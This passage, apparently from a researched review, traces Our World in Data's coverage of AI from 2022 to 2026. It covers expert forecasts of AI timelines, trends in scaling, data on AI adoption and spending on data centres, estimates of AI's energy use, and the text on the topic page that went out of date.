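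Occupations are made up of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to do every task should expect them to do every occupation. Yet the answers for tasks and occupations were 77 years apart, about twice the distance between 2022 and 2061. Asking for a year instead of a probability made a smaller difference. It moved the date from 2068 to 2054 in the same edition, and from 2070 to 2050 in Zhang's survey.

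Roser puts the wording effect in an appendix, but he says in the main text that logically identical questions can get very different answers. He also warns that experts in a technology are not necessarily good at predicting it. His example is Wilbur Wright, who said that in 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, he had expected human flight to be 50 years away. No one can know how the experts who ignored the survey would have answered. Similar surveys found only small differences between those who replied and those who didn't, but these comparisons covered only measurable things such as citations and years in the field.

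After these caveats, Roser concludes that experts disagree widely but most take very powerful AI seriously. The surveys support this well, since experts whose forecasts differ by decades can still agree that the prospect is real. He also makes a stronger claim, that most people who study the question see a 50% chance of *transformative* AI within 50 years. The surveys asked about human-level AI, so this claim relies on his own view that human-level AI would transform the world.

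A forecast with a 50% chance is also as likely to be wrong as right, so Roser wanted researchers to ask about higher probabilities, such as 80%. Higher probabilities give later dates. In Zhang's survey, the experts on average gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060, and a 90% chance by 2105.

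## Reception and later updates

### Readers and republications

In reply to a reader's question in June 2023, Mathieu called the AI coverage a great success. It had drawn page views in six figures, and he knew of no negative reaction. Of the five articles, readers had shared *Technology over the long run* and *The brief history of artificial intelligence* the most. He said other publications, such as *The Economist*, had also reused Epoch's data.

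The site's COVID-19 work drew a far larger audience. Mathieu said nothing else the team had published came within an order of magnitude of it. When another reader asked which work had the most impact, he also named articles on food and energy by his colleague Hannah Ritchie and Roser's essays on global living conditions, but nothing on AI. The AI articles were only about six months old, so the omission is weak evidence about their impact.

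Other websites republished some of the articles. In February 2023, the World Economic Forum republished the article on timelines as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* by Roser (2023). According to a summary at the top, 90% of experts "believe it's plausible" that the AI transformation could happen within 100 years. The summary omits that the experts' dates were for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The republished version also omits Roser's appendix, so its readers learned that wording affects the answers but not how large the effect is.

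Will Aldred (2023) posted a link to the article, with excerpts, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 7 February, the date now on the article. Members' votes gave the post, *AI timelines*, a score of 101.

Mathieu thought the main limitation was that the team had published everything "just a few weeks before the ChatGPT/GPT-4 craze started". The earliest dated article came out on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so his description is accurate only if "the craze" refers to the following months, when interest kept growing and OpenAI released GPT-4. By June the team was working on what he called an interim update.

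### Revisions in 2023 and 2024

That update was probably the one Our World in Data announced on 21 September 2023, which added key insights and 23 new charts to the AI topic page. This confirms that the 2023 in the page's citation refers to a revision. If the team kept all 29 original charts, the collection grew to 52. Mathieu had said that key insights, a short overview of a topic, helped policymakers see the broader picture quickly.

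The articles changed much less. In October 2024 Roser edited *The brief history of artificial intelligence* and his essay on how AI is transforming the world. He described the changes as a few adjustments to grammar and layout.

New findings mostly appeared in data insights. On 30 August 2024, Our World in Data (2024) reported that funding for generative AI, which produces text or images and includes ChatGPT, had reached $22.4 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 amount and about 25 times the 2019 amount. Total investment in AI had meanwhile fallen from its peak in 2021, the last year in Roser's investment article, so extending the upward trend in his chart would have overestimated the total.

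### Samborska's article on scaling

Samborska's article of 20 January 2025, Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), updated the history of training computation and covered two other inputs, training data and parameters. She argued that recent progress had come more from building larger systems than from scientific breakthroughs. Her figures, from Epoch AI, describe growth since 2010:

- Training data doubled every nine to ten months. For large language models, it tripled every year.
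- The number of parameters doubled about every year.
- Training computation doubled about every six months, and the largest system had reached 50 billion petaFLOP.

To illustrate the last figure, Samborska wrote that a high-end graphics card would need about 45,000 years to do the same work. She also estimated that GPT-4's training text was more than 2,000 times as long as the English Wikipedia. Shannon's mouse Theseus, the first system on her charts, learned from 40 data points.

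The three growth rates are consistent with one another. By the rule of thumb for language models, training computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If one doubles every 12 months and the other every 9.5, their product doubles in:

1 ÷ (1/12 + 1/9.5) ≈ 5.3 months

The new record also bears on a question that Sevilla and colleagues had left open, whether computation for the largest systems was doubling every six months or every ten. Fifty billion petaFLOP is 20 times PaLM's 2.5 billion, or about 4.3 doublings. Google published its paper on PaLM in April 2022, at most 33 months before the record system:

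33 months ÷ 4.3 ≈ 7.7 months per doubling

The true figure is lower if the record system came out well before Samborska wrote. This fits six months somewhat better than ten, though two systems are weak evidence for a trend.

Samborska noted that the computing speed a dollar buys was doubling about every 2.5 years, which is growth of about 32% a year. Training computation was growing fourfold each year, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of its growth. Companies also had to spend about three times as much each year (4 ÷ 1.32) or run their hardware for longer.

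Her claim about breakthroughs is harder to check, because charts of growing inputs can't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. Another data insight, *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years*, attributes the rise of these systems mainly to algorithms, particularly the transformer. This design, introduced around 2017, lets a system consider the words of a sentence together instead of one at a time. The two accounts are compatible if the transformer made larger language models worth building, but that would mean at least one breakthrough was essential.

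Samborska also warned that larger systems can gain abilities suddenly, which would make harmful behaviour difficult to anticipate. Her example was three-digit addition, which language models could do easily only once they reached a certain size. In an endnote she mentioned researchers who think such jumps depend largely on how people score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 13% of the time (0.5<sup>3</sup>). If its accuracy per digit then rises to 90%, which is less than double, its score on whole answers rises almost sixfold, to about 73% (0.9<sup>3</sup>).

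The article ends with a promise to update the charts of computation, data and parameters every month. It isn't clear whether the team has kept this promise. On 17 April 2026, the suggested citation for *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* by Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) still gave 2025 as the year of the Epoch data, but that chart does not show any of the three measures Samborska named. The promise was still in a copy of the article archived in November 2026, after she had left.

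### From inputs to use

The 2022 coverage centred on training computation, but from 2025 more of the new material was about what AI does and who uses it. In an early example, a data insight of 14 May, Our World in Data (2025) reported that the best systems could do software tasks that take people 20 minutes. Before 2023, they could manage only tasks that take people about 10 seconds, such as selecting the right file. That is a 120-fold increase in a little over two years. Our World in Data added that AI might do tasks that take people days or longer if developments kept pace for a few more years. Minutes of human work are much easier to picture than petaFLOP, which Mathieu had called a poor introduction for newcomers.

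Our World in Data charted the distance passengers travelled in driverless taxis in California as a measure of AI in daily use. The distance stayed below half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and reached nearly five million by September 2025. All the recent growth came from Waymo, because its competitor Cruise had stopped operating in late 2023.

The 2026 chart of generative AI adoption covers the whole world but relies on much more estimation. According to Mathieu and colleagues, Microsoft observes visits to 19 AI tools, mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, and scales the numbers up to each country's working-age population. A single visit during the period counts as use, so the chart can't distinguish people who rely on AI every day from people who tried it once. Where Microsoft has too little data, it gives a country the average for its region. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa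 therefore have identical values, which makes the chart less useful for comparing neighbouring countries there than for comparing regions. Our World in Data last updated the chart on 12 June 2026 and expects new figures in January 2027.

Data on public opinion is scarcer. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) explains that most surveys ask a question only once, which makes it hard to see attitudes change. The team found two surveys that the polling firm YouGov repeats twice a year. One, with results from January 2021 to January 2026, asks working Americans how worried they are that their work could be automated. The other asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Both cover only the United States.

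Our World in Data also came to treat infrastructure as a separate subject. *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026) put construction spending at more than $2.4 billion a month in January 2026, about 16 times the level in early 2014 and nearly three times that when ChatGPT came out. The figure excludes servers and other hardware. The economics blog Conversable Economist used a later version of the chart, with data to June 2026, in *Data Center Spending in US* (2026) and found no sign of the rise slowing.

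Our World in Data covered hardware separately in *NVIDIA's revenue from data centers and AI has grown 1,300-fold* (2026), using sales figures from NVIDIA, which supplies about 85% of AI chips. The company's quarterly revenue from data centres and AI rose from $57 million in early 2014 to more than $75 billion in early 2026. US data centre construction, at $2.4 billion a month, comes to only about $7 billion a quarter. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since NVIDIA sells worldwide and the construction figure is in 2021 prices, but the buildings clearly account for a small part of the cost.

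Our World in Data still covers test scores, and it lists a chart of the share of problems that AI models solve on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

### Energy

Our World in Data's AI coverage extended to electricity, a subject the publication already knew well. By April 2026 it had filed a chart page under AI, *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* by Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues (2023). On 20 July, Ritchie, the deputy editor, published *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). She used estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that AI-focused centres used about a third of those terawatt-hours.

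Ritchie argued that data centres' share of global electricity use matters less than where they are. Data centres used about 5% of electricity in the United States, but more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. A typical ChatGPT question takes about 0.3 watt-hours, a small amount compared with the roughly 17,000 watt-hours a day that the average person in the European Union accounts for. Requests with very long inputs, or to AI agents that reason through a task, can take 40 or 50 watt-hours, so electricity use is more of a concern for heavy users.

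Ritchie also acknowledged in her article how uncertain the totals are. S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is 788 terawatt-hours, which is 303 terawatt-hours, or about 60%, higher than the IEA's. Ritchie wrote that cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P includes, would explain almost two-thirds of the difference, but her range of 150 to 200 terawatt-hours for mining would explain between half and two-thirds.

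Our World in Data featured the article in its 31 July newsletter, *Economic inequality, AI energy use, Hannah Ritchie's book, and more* (2026). However, it filed the article under energy, and its AI topic page did not list the article in November.

### What stayed as it was in 2022

On 11 November 2026, the charts on Our World in Data's AI topic page were much more current than the text around them. Samborska's article was still the newest on the page, and the introduction had hardly changed. It differed from an older version mainly in small choices of wording, such as "following decades" instead of "next decades".

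The clearest example is Roser's sentence that AI systems are "not yet able to produce long, coherent texts". A copy of the history article archived on 4 March 2026 still contains it. The October 2024 edit left it in, although that August the data insight on funding had described GPT-4 and Claude as able to write essays. Three months after the edit, Samborska wrote that AI could solve complex maths problems and write software. Roser's sentence is in the present tense, and readers can tell that it describes 2022 only from the date at the top of the article.

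Roser's claims about public attention have also become dated. In the timelines article, he wrote that most people hardly think about the future of AI and that discussions of the world's future often leave it out. Within a year of the launch, governments had held an international summit on AI safety and begun working on regulation.

The forecasts in that article are easier to recognise as old because Roser dated the Metaculus forecast of 2040 to November 2022. But a copy from December 2025 still had the 2061 median and called the 2022 survey the "most recent study" by Grace and her colleagues. Our World in Data also kept Roser's endnote about including higher probabilities in future updates, though no such update had appeared by then.

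The same researchers had run a larger survey in the autumn of 2023. The experts as a group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Both surveys defined human-level AI the same way, so the change in wording that had moved earlier dates by decades can't explain the shift.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) gives a similar date for a different milestone, the point when AI outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" had also risen since the panel began, from 38% to 53%.

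Neither result shows that 2061 is wrong, since nobody yet knows the right date. But the experts whose median answer was 2061 responded months before ChatGPT was released.
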